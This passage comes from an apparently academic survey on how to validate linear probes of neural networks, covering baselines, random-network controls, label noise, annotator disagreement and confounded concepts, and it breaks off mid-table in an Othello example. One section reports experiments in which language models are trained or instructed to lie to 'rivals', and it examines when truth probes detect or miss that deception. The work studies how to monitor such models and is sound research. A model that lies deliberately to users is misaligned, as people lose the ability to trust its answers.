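Subtracting a baseline can also understate what the activations add. If they held only the information about harm that word counts miss, a probe would score below the baseline, and the subtraction would make the activations look useless. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, then measuring the improvement. In ELMo, simple subtraction gave the first layer a lead of 0.04 bits over the second in part-of-speech information. The new method halved that lead, because part of it had come from information already available in the input.

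### Untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Probing is among the methods that yield plausible findings on such networks. The others include:

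- feature attribution, which marks the parts of an input that most affect the output;
- sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate features;
- circuit discovery, which looks for the components behind a behaviour;
- causal abstraction, which matches a network's parts to the steps of a simpler algorithm.

Probes can succeed on a random network because it still turns different words into different activations. Random layers scramble the information about which word was the input but leave much of it readable, so a probe can learn which words go with which label.

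The paper proposes a statistical test. Researchers probe the trained network, then randomise its weights and train a new probe, repeating this B times. If k of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks scores as well as the trained network, p is about 0.01. If 20 do, p is about 0.21, and the trained network's score is unremarkable.

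The paper ran this test on BERT, another early language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, but the probe's score there is no evidence that training added to what the words already supplied.

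Another baseline tests what the layers of a small model, Pythia-160m, add to the geographic information in its word vectors. The paper kept the trained word vectors, randomised only the layers above them, and measured the probes by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that they predict. Probes on the word vectors alone predicted places' coordinates with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to 0.38. Trained layers did slightly better than the random baseline and were clearly ahead of it by the end.

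Beating random networks is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. Its larger proposal is to treat any explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state what they want to explain and what kinds of explanation they will consider, then report their uncertainty and test the result against specific alternatives, such as a partly trained network. If several incompatible explanations fit equally well, the paper says researchers should report all of them. For example, a probe's scores might fit both "harmful" and "violent-sounding" on every test prompt, and comparing the probe with random networks wouldn't help researchers choose between those two explanations.

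### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines the idea of a baseline with an upper limit. The floor is the best prediction possible from some restricted information, such as word counts. The ceiling is the best prediction possible from everything the model received. The distance between them is the headroom, and Garg measures how much of it a probe recovers:

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

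Suppose a harmfulness probe has an accuracy of 0.80. If the floor is 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.85, the probe recovers 0.10 of the 0.15 gap between them, or two thirds. If the floor were 0.78 with the same ceiling, the same accuracy would recover only 0.02 of a 0.07 gap, or 29%.

When a probe's score drops on new data, the data may contain less information about the target, though people usually suspect that the model's representation has broken down. Garg tested this with small networks that read the results of several simulated studies and estimated the effect the studies were all measuring. To weight the studies correctly, a network had to infer how much the true effect varied from study to study. Garg probed for the studies' combined precision, which depends on that variation.

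When Garg switched to noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the network's prediction error rose at least twelvefold. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because noisier results contain less information about the hidden variation, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between the floor and the ceiling before the switch and 82% after it, so the representation was about as good as the data allowed. A harmfulness probe's score could fall in the same way if users began sending short, ambiguous messages, since even a perfect reader would find those harder to classify.

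Garg also computed text-only floors for several well-known probes. Truth probes scored well on statements about which of two numbers is larger, but a classifier using only the text also scored 0.97 or better. A much better test was to train on number comparisons and then classify statements about Spanish–English translation. The text classifier fell to 0.49, no better than guessing, while the published probes reached 0.97. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social class scored 0.94 to 0.98, but the text alone was enough to score 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal those attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them.

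The main difficulty is finding the ceiling. Garg could calculate it for the simulated studies, but nobody can calculate how well a perfect reader would predict harm labels. An estimate that is too low makes the probe look better than it is. Setting the ceiling to 1, as Garg does for most of the language-model probes, makes the probe look worse than it is. The ceiling also depends on the labels, because even a perfect reader can't predict an annotator's random slips.

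### Accuracy without the concept

A probe can recover most of the headroom without having found the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes*, where they trained probes on an image classifier to detect 148 kinds of object. For each kind, such as horses, they collected pictures that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing a horse, and trained a second probe with those pictures as its positive examples. The second probe's training pictures contained no horses, yet such probes detected their objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

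The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear together, had a similarity of only 0.44. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from things that appear alongside the object. For example, a car probe responded to roads and vegetation.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measurement to use alongside accuracy. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after replacing the background with a random picture that doesn't contain the object. The segmentation score is the share of the evidence for the object that comes from the part of the image the object occupies. Robustness measures how little the probe's reading changes, relative to the change in activations, when an edit leaves the object in place. The table compares ordinary probes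 with two alternatives. One takes the difference between the average activations with and without the object, and the other learns from outlines of the object.

| Type of probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Difference of averages | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Trained on outlines | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
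| Ordinary classifier, same weights across the image | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Trained on outlines, same weights across the image | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

Among the probes in the first three rows, the one with the lowest ordinary accuracy does best on every other measure, so choosing by accuracy would have ruled it out. Using the same weights at every position helps, probably because whether something is a horse doesn't depend on where it is in the picture.

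None of the probes does well on hard accuracy, though. The probes may be relying on backgrounds that the network itself keeps separate from objects, or the network may represent "horse in a field" as a unit. In the second case, a probe that fails on a horse at the beach is reading the network correctly. These measurements show how closely a probe matches the human concept, which may differ from the model's.

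### Errors in the labels

Even a good probe will disagree with bad labels, and bad labels are concentrated among the disputed cases. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs that other researchers had relabelled. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the 1,892 images where all 66 of Guo's main classifiers disagreed with the original label. Those images are under 4% of the set but include about a fifth of all the mislabelled ones.

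Safety benchmarks may also contain wrong labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 apparent failures of its harmful-prompt classifier on public benchmarks. It attributed 51.5% to wrong labels and 45.6% to the classifier, and called the rest controversial. We should treat this split with some caution, since the classifier's developer applied its own definition of harm and had an interest in the outcome.

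A team can reduce that risk by having annotators relabel the prompts where the probe's output differs from the label, without showing them the outputs. It should mix in some prompts where the two match. If the team corrects labels only where they differ from the probe's output, the probe's score can only go up, and the team will miss errors that the probe and the labels share.

### Where annotators disagree

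Some prompts have no correct label to restore. Agreement is usually measured with kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and reached a kappa of 0.55. *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, reports an average kappa of 0.31 for whether a model's response was harmful. Its annotators split on 143 of 525 cases, and a further rater called 57 of those harmful and 86 safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that language models used as annotators also disagree, with pairs of them giving conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples in a safety dataset.

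Annotators who choose different labels do not always disagree. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their differences and often decided that both answers were right. Before the review, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. When compatible answers and corrected mistakes were also counted as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining differences were matters of interpretation.

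Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested more directly whether annotators disagreed through carelessness. They used social media posts whose annotators had highlighted the words behind each decision. If the disagreements came from misreading, annotators who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. But among pairs who disagreed between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% had more than half of their highlighted words in common, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. These annotators seem to have read the post the same way but used different thresholds for "hateful".

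Where people draw that line also depends partly on who they are. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harm. The ratings varied most for prompts of moderate to high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature mentions in cases of self-harm. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These effects were small. Annotators' traits explained about 2% of the variation, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

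A team can test the labels by checking whether the probe disagrees with them more often on prompts where annotators split. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, made this comparison for classifiers that detect sexist comments in Arabic, using labels from three native speakers per comment. GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained for the task disagreed with the majority label on 30% to 45% of the comments that split the annotators, but on only 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones.

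When the three annotators split two to one, an annotator picked at random disagrees with the majority a third of the time, so the models' disagreement rate of 30% to 45% is not much worse than a person's. On unanimous comments, no annotator disagrees with the majority, so the models' rate of 9% to 23% needs another explanation.

The pattern was different for four models built mainly for Arabic. They flagged as sexist 27% to 52% of the comments that all three annotators had called not sexist. On Egyptian comments, they made errors about as often when the annotators agreed as when they split, or more often, so contested labels can't explain the pattern. GPT-5.6 Terra also made a recognisable kind of error, flagging comments such as religious advice on modesty. It still did so after reading the annotators' definition of sexism, though less often. Because these errors share a theme and continued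 after the model read the definition, they look more like a difference in concept than noise in the labels.

If disputes between the probe and the labels cluster on prompts that split the annotators, that is only weak evidence against the labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that comments that divided the annotators were also borderline for the models, so a probe that often errs near its threshold would produce the same clustering even if the majority labels were reasonable. Disputes over prompts on which the annotators were unanimous are strong evidence that something other than the labels is wrong.

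The team will need several annotators for each prompt to run this test, because a model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute for disagreement between annotators. The best of Bazaid and Zubiaga's models ranked comments that divided annotators above unanimous ones with an AUROC of only 0.67.

### Passing and failing

A probe could pass these controls while detecting only violent vocabulary, even in a model that also represents harm. It could be selective because it doesn't need to memorise anything. It could beat untrained networks and recover much of the headroom if training had taught the model to group violent words together and the team's text baseline was crude. It could also agree with unanimous labels on nearly every prompt. The controls rule out only the alternatives that someone has thought to test, and testing this one requires prompts that contain violent words without harm, or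 harm without violent words.

A failed control is ambiguous too. A harm probe that can't beat word counts may have too few training examples or be reading the wrong layer. The model may encode harm in a way that no linear probe can detect. Or the probe may be sound and the model may have no such concept. Researchers studying board-game networks have got a failing probe to work just by changing its labels.

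As a positive control, the team can train the same kind of probe, at the same layer and with the same number of examples, on a property that the model certainly represents and that word counts predict poorly. If that probe also fails, the method is probably at fault. If it succeeds, the team has more reason to suspect that the model doesn't represent harm as the labels define it, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can detect.

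## Experiments that separate concepts which usually occur together

Violent wording and harm occur together so often that a probe for one can look like a probe for the other. Psychologists had the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and in the 1950s they worked out what evidence they needed to tell such concepts apart.

### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If a psychologist says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, because ambitious students would also sweat. The psychologist could respond by threatening the students' finances instead, which should worry anxious students whatever their ambitions. It would also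 support the anxiety interpretation if the scores correlated with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims.

Construct validity is the evidence that a score measures the concept it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists needed it whenever they had no fully adequate standard to compare a test with. Harm and honesty have no such standard, since human labels for both are fallible. Cronbach and Meehl also warned that when two tests fail to agree as expected, the result alone can't show whether the fault lies with one test, the other test or the concept. The same is true when a probe disagrees with human labels.

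A measure can become more trustworthy than the standard first used to judge it. People first judged temperature by how hot things felt, but they came to trust thermometers over their own skin because different observers got the same readings and samples of one material always melted at nearly the same temperature. A team would need similar evidence for a probe before trusting it over the labels.

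*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes two kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same thing. Evidence is discriminant when it shows that the test does not agree too closely with measures of something else. The paper's classic example of failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. The test's section on sense of humour correlated at 0.48 with a comprehension section from a general test of mental alertness, but only at about 0.30 with two of its own other sections. That gave psychologists little reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

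*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the general "abilities" researchers extracted from benchmark scores using factor analysis were largely a proxy for model size.

Convergent evidence also has to come from independent methods. Two harmfulness probes trained on the same prompts will probably agree, but Campbell and Fiske would call that agreement reliability, because the probes use nearly the same method.

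### Why accuracy is not enough

The usual evidence for a probe is its AUROC on held-out examples. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves that even a perfect AUROC can't show what a score measures. Let T be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and let N be 1 if the prompt sounds violent and 0 otherwise. N is a nuisance attribute, a property distinct from the target that may be correlated with it. The proof compares a probe whose score is T with one whose score is T + 0.5N.

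| Request | T | N | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| How to get a confused relative to sign over her house | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| How to kill a Python process | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| How to bake bread | 0 | 0 | 0 |

T and T + 0.5N both rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one, so both probes have an AUROC of 1. But changing "kill a Python process" to "stop a Python process" leaves T at 0 and lowers T + 0.5N from 0.5 to 0. The same argument works for any weight on N between 0 and 1.

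Larger weights can also go undetected. Suppose 90% of the harmful test prompts and 10% of the harmless ones are violently worded, and a probe's score is T + 2N, where T is 1 for harmful prompts, N is 1 for violently worded prompts, and each is otherwise 0. The probe misranks a harmful and a harmless prompt only when the harmful one is mildly worded, scoring 1, and the harmless one is violently worded, scoring 2. This happens in 10% × 10% = 1% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99. If we test the same probe only on prompts where harm and wording disagree, it misranks every pair and its AUROC is 0.

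### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein measured how much this matters using two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of target and nuisance. In restaurant reviews, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. In Amazon product reviews, the target was a negative opinion, and the nuisance was negation words such as "not" and "never" in one pair and first-person words such as "I" and "my" in the other.

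For each pair and each model, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes that differed in layer and fitting method. The target and the nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the examples in each training sample.

Klein then tested the probes on texts in which only the nuisance had changed. Crowd workers had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews. A language model made the others by swapping names and pronouns or by rephrasing, for example from "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language models compared each edited text with its original, without knowing which was which, and Klein kept only the edits that both accepted. These were 41% of the restaurant edits, 93% of the gender edits, and a percentage in between for the Amazon edits. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 on the scale described next.

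Klein expressed each shift as a fraction of the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A shift of 0 means the nuisance has no average effect, and a shift of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target. The table gives the range of shifts among probes whose AUROCs were statistically equivalent to the best, after training with 90% agreement. The best AUROC was at least 0.966 in every case.

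| Target | Nuisance attribute | Shift on Qwen | Shift on Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative opinion | First-person words | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For one of the Qwen probes, rewriting the comments about the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way from one class to the other. The most accurate restaurant probes all responded to changes in the service, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19, so they passed a convergent test. The extent of their differences showed up only in the discriminant test. Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC wouldn't have helped reliably, because among competitive probes a higher AUROC went with more sensitivity to the nuisance in some settings and less in others.

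The main cause was the probes' training data. When Klein's training samples tied each nuisance equally closely to negative opinions, the typical shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. If the probes had picked up an association from ordinary language, negation should have affected them more, because negation words appear in 64% of negative Amazon reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%).

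Training on decorrelated examples, where the target and nuisance agreed only half the time, removed most of the systematic effect. The average shift for the most accurate probes fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon pairs, and to between 0.02 and 0.28 for the restaurant reviews on Qwen. In those restaurant reviews, individual service scores still typically moved by about 0.25 when the food comments changed, but in different directions, and much of this movement cancelled out in the average.

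Some of this remaining sensitivity may come from how the models represent the two concepts. The direction that separates good from bad service had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83 with the direction that separates good from bad food, so a probe that follows the service direction will also respond to food, no matter how balanced its training data is.

Klein also tried a remedy that needs labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. Klein removed the nuisance's direction from the activations before training probes, then chose the probe that best ranked examples where the target and nuisance disagree. For restaurant reviews on Qwen, this reduced the average shift from 0.69 to 0.34 and lowered the AUROC by 0.007. For biographies, it reduced the shift from 0.22 to 0.03.

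An additional experiment, on toxic comments, tests the concept closest to harmfulness. The nuisance was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. After training on data where toxicity and the nuisance agreed 90% of the time, the most accurate probes ranked harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither, even though the best AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.94. On decorrelated data the best AUROCs fell to 0.83 and 0.84, so part of the earlier accuracy had come from the mention of a group. The edits in this experiment were less trustworthy because swapping one group for another often changed what the comment claimed, as in a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple. The judges rejected most of the swaps.

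The judging had other weaknesses. One judge was the model that wrote the machine edits, and the two judges often disagreed. Klein tested the judges by planting errors in edits they had already accepted. At most 8% of the reversed opinions got past both judges, but up to 18% of the changes in an opinion's strength did.

Klein's edits show which features of a text affect a score, but not whether the model uses those features. If a harmfulness probe stops reacting to violent words after a team trains it on prompts where harm and violent wording are uncorrelated, the activations must carry information about harm that a linear probe can separate from wording. At least part of the original probe's reaction was therefore an error in the probe. The model might still base its refusals on wording. If the retrained probe still reacts to violent words, the model may have merged the two concepts, or the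 probe may be reading the wrong layer or have too few training examples.

### When two labels agree on every example

Rebalancing is impossible if the training data contain no disagreements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this situation in a simple game about lying. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

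Suppose we train a truth probe on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The true value and the answer the game prescribes are then the same on every example, so we can't tell from the labels which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite.

It follows that the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to exactly 1 on rival trials. The proof has three steps:

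1. On ally trials the two sets of labels are identical. Training a truth probe and training a prescribed-answer probe are therefore the same calculation, and they produce the same score S.
2. The AUROC for truth on rival trials is the chance that S is higher on a trial whose true value is 1 than on one whose true value is 0, with a tie counting as one half.
3. On rival trials the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true value is 0. The AUROC for the prescribed answer is therefore the chance that S is higher on the trial whose true value is 0. Between them, the two chances cover every outcome, so they add up to 1.

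A truth probe that scores 0.1 on rival trials therefore scores 0.9 as a probe for the prescribed answer. We'd expect this result if the probe had been tracking the prescribed answer all along, so the low score doesn't by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu tested this on models trained to lie through rewards and on models instructed to lie. The rewards favoured true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. For each model, Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials only and another on a mixture of ally and rival trials, always with the true value as the label. The table gives each probe's AUROC for predicting the true value on the same held-out rival trials, using final-layer activations.

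| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Mixed-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gave every rival the same value | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gave every rival the same value | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

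A linear probe could still recover the true value perfectly from the activations of the models that lied. The last two rows show that aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail. Those models had learned to give every rival the same value, whatever the truth, and their ally-trained probes ranked the truth fairly well. The labels are consistent with either reading, so only trials on which the labels differ can show which one a particular probe has learned.

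Reversing the sign of Gemma's ally-trained probe would also give a near-perfect score on rival trials, but the reversed probe would get the ally trials wrong. The mixed-trained probe has to get both kinds of trial right. No weighted sum of "the prescribed answer is 1" and "the user is a rival" separates true values of 1 from true values of 0 in all four combinations, so the probe must be using something else.

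The result also depended on the layer. Gemma's ally-trained probe ranked the truth correctly in the middle of the network but began to fail at around layers 24 to 26 of 42. This may be because later layers increasingly encode the answer the model is about to give.

Jayabahu acknowledges several limits. The most important is that the prompt states the secret value, so the mixed-trained probe may be reading a copy of those words instead of anything resembling a belief. To test this, Jayabahu made some models work the value out, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the mixed-trained probe was at chance until layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated value by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But these models lied to rivals only part of the time, and three attempts to use rewards to make a model lie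 about a value it had to work out failed.

The comparison between the probes was also uneven, since mixed training used about 700 examples and ally training about 350. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels rather than from having more data. Mixed training also needs labelled examples of the model lying, and a team watching for a lie it has never caught won't have them. Other researchers have reported deception probes that score below chance, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains those results.

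### Refitting a probe or freezing it

A team that compares a model before and after further training, or under different prompts, has to decide whether to train a new probe each time. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions for dealing with rivals, without changing its weights. A probe trained on one wording and applied, frozen, to the other 14 had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, which on their own would suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth.

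The refitted and frozen probes differed most under one wording. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation on honest examples couldn't have distinguished them, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The model's behaviour didn't explain the difference either. It lied to rivals 80.5% of the time under this wording and 80.3% under another, where the refitted probe scored 0.998.

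Jayabahu trained a probe on stated values, then applied it without retraining to a Gemma model that had to work the value out. This frozen probe scored only 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether the old direction still works, and a refitted one tests what a new probe can learn from the new activations. A difference between their scores doesn't by itself show that the model's concept has changed. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores.

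### Truth probes and the word "not"

Aliasing also explains why Herrmann and Levinstein found that truth probes trained on statements without "not" did badly when the test included negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that two directions were involved. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), one direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", while the other works for affirmative statements but swaps true and false for negated ones.

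We can think of the second direction as encoding whether the statement would be true without its "not". "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but "The city of Paris is in Australia" is false. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be +1 or −1 according to whether the statement is true once we delete any "not". A probe that uses both directions has the score

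S = g·t + p·b

where g and p are the weights it gives them. In affirmative statements b equals t, so S = (g + p)t. In negated ones b is the opposite of t, so S = (g − p)t. Training on affirmative statements can make g + p large but can't determine how much of the total belongs to each. If p is larger than g, the probe will get the negated statements backwards.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found separate directions in Llama-2 for whether a statement is true, whether it would be true without its "not", and whether it contains "not".

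Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, repeated the test on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Vicidomini then combined the truth directions from affirmative and negated statements. In the equation above, this means adding g + p to g − p, which cancels p and leaves only g. The combined direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

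Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the two-direction account depends on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both. At layer 7, the direction that "not" reverses accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction accounted for more after that. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the earlier paper had described one stage of the model's processing.

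So a probe that gets negated statements backwards at layer 7 may be reading the model correctly. By that layer, the model seems to have worked out whether Paris and Australia go together but not yet fully accounted for the "not". A team that tested only layer 7 could wrongly conclude that the model has no concept of truth that covers negation. In Jayabahu's game, probes instead read the truth in the middle layers and failed near the end. A disagreement at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole.

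Negated statements can also help test whether a truth probe only tracks likelihood. True statements such as "The city of Beijing is in China" are usually also likely ones. In the forum discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a commenter points out that negation reverses this, since people rarely write that Beijing is not in some other country. Truth and Llama-2's estimate of likelihood correlated at −0.63 for one set of negated city statements and at −0.89 for a set about translation. Truth probes still often worked on these sets, which they shouldn't have if they tracked only likelihood. The post's author agrees but notes that this test can't separate what is true from what people believe.

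Other types of truth may need separate tests. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual statements failed to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, but that training probes on all the types together produced a direction that worked across them. As with negation, a probe's failure on a new type of example didn't show that the model lacked a shared direction.

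### Separating "harmful" from "sounds harmful"

The experiments suggest a procedure for any disputed probe. The team lists the concepts that could explain the probe's scores, finds or writes examples that fit some of those concepts but not others, and then retrains the probe with those examples included.

For harmfulness, the team needs all four combinations in the earlier table, in roughly equal numbers. Random sampling is an inefficient way to get them. If two candidate labels agree on a share γ of prompts, finding n disagreements takes about

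n / (1 − γ)

random prompts. If "harmful" and "sounds harmful" agree 95% of the time, a team needs about 500 prompts to find 25 disagreements. At 99% agreement it needs 2,500, and at 100% no sample is large enough. It is usually easier to write the disagreements deliberately.

XSTest supplies only half of what the team needs, because alarming words are common in both its safe and its unsafe prompts. It has many prompts like the Python one but few like bread recipes or politely worded fraud. Tsatsos's probes, trained on XSTest, still flagged many harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. A simple correlation between wording and harm in the training data is a less obvious explanation for these errors than it would be for most probes. The model's directions for harm and alarming wording may overlap, as the directions for food and service did in Klein's experiment. Subtler differences in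 wording between XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts could also be responsible.

After training the new probe, the team should test it with edits that change the wording but not the harm. It might replace "kill" with "stop" in the Python prompt, or reword the request about the confused relative to say "trick a senile woman out of her house". It also needs placebo edits, such as replacing "process" with "program", and edits that change the harm, to check that the probe responds to it. People who don't know the purpose of each edit should check whether the harm has stayed the same. For example, "How do I get rid of my neighbour?" sounds milder than "How do I kill my neighbour?", but it could be an innocent question about moving house.

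If the original probe flagged the Python prompts but the new one doesn't, and the new one still flags the politely worded fraud, then the original probe's scores no longer support the claim that the model confuses violent words with harm. If the new probe still flags the Python prompts at every layer, the team should run a positive control before attributing the errors to the model, checking that a similar probe can separate another pair of closely related concepts.

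The team should also put "the model is about to refuse" on its list. A well-behaved model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so on its ordinary prompts "harmful" and "about to refuse" always coincide, as the truth and the prescribed answer do in Jayabahu's ally trials. Llama 2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts separate the two, as do harmful requests that a model has answered. On a test set made up entirely of such failures, the two labels are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for harm and for refusal must add up to 1. If a probe trained only on ordinary prompts has an AUROC of 0.1 for harm on that set, it has probably been predicting refusals. The team would need to retrain it with some of those failures included, labelled for harm, before it could tell whether the model represents harm separately from the decision to refuse.

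## Othello and chess networks whose concepts turned out to differ from the labels

Linear probes for the board failed on a network that played Othello until a researcher changed the labels. This is the clearest case of a failing probe that pointed to a different concept. Nobody had guessed that concept beforehand, whereas a team can guess in advance that its harm probe might be predicting refusals.

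Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of the squares played. The model, Othello-GPT, wasn't given the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

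The network might have done this by keeping track of the board. To find out, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

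### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes a neuron that activated on odd-numbered moves, when Black was to play, if square D1 was white and E2 was black. On even-numbered moves, it activated if those colours were reversed. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the current player's. Nanda then trained a linear probe on odd-numbered moves alone. It was nearly perfect on those moves, and it also worked fairly well on even-numbered moves once Nanda swapped black and white in its output.

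Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. On 1,000 held-out games, linear probes with these labels reached 99.6% accuracy at their best layer, compared with 75.0% for probes with the labels black, white and empty.

We can show why the original labels defeated a linear probe. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If we write a disc's colour c as +1 for black and −1 for white, then

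c = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. Suppose it scores each disc as αm + βt + γ, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

| m | t | Colour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Black | α + β + γ |
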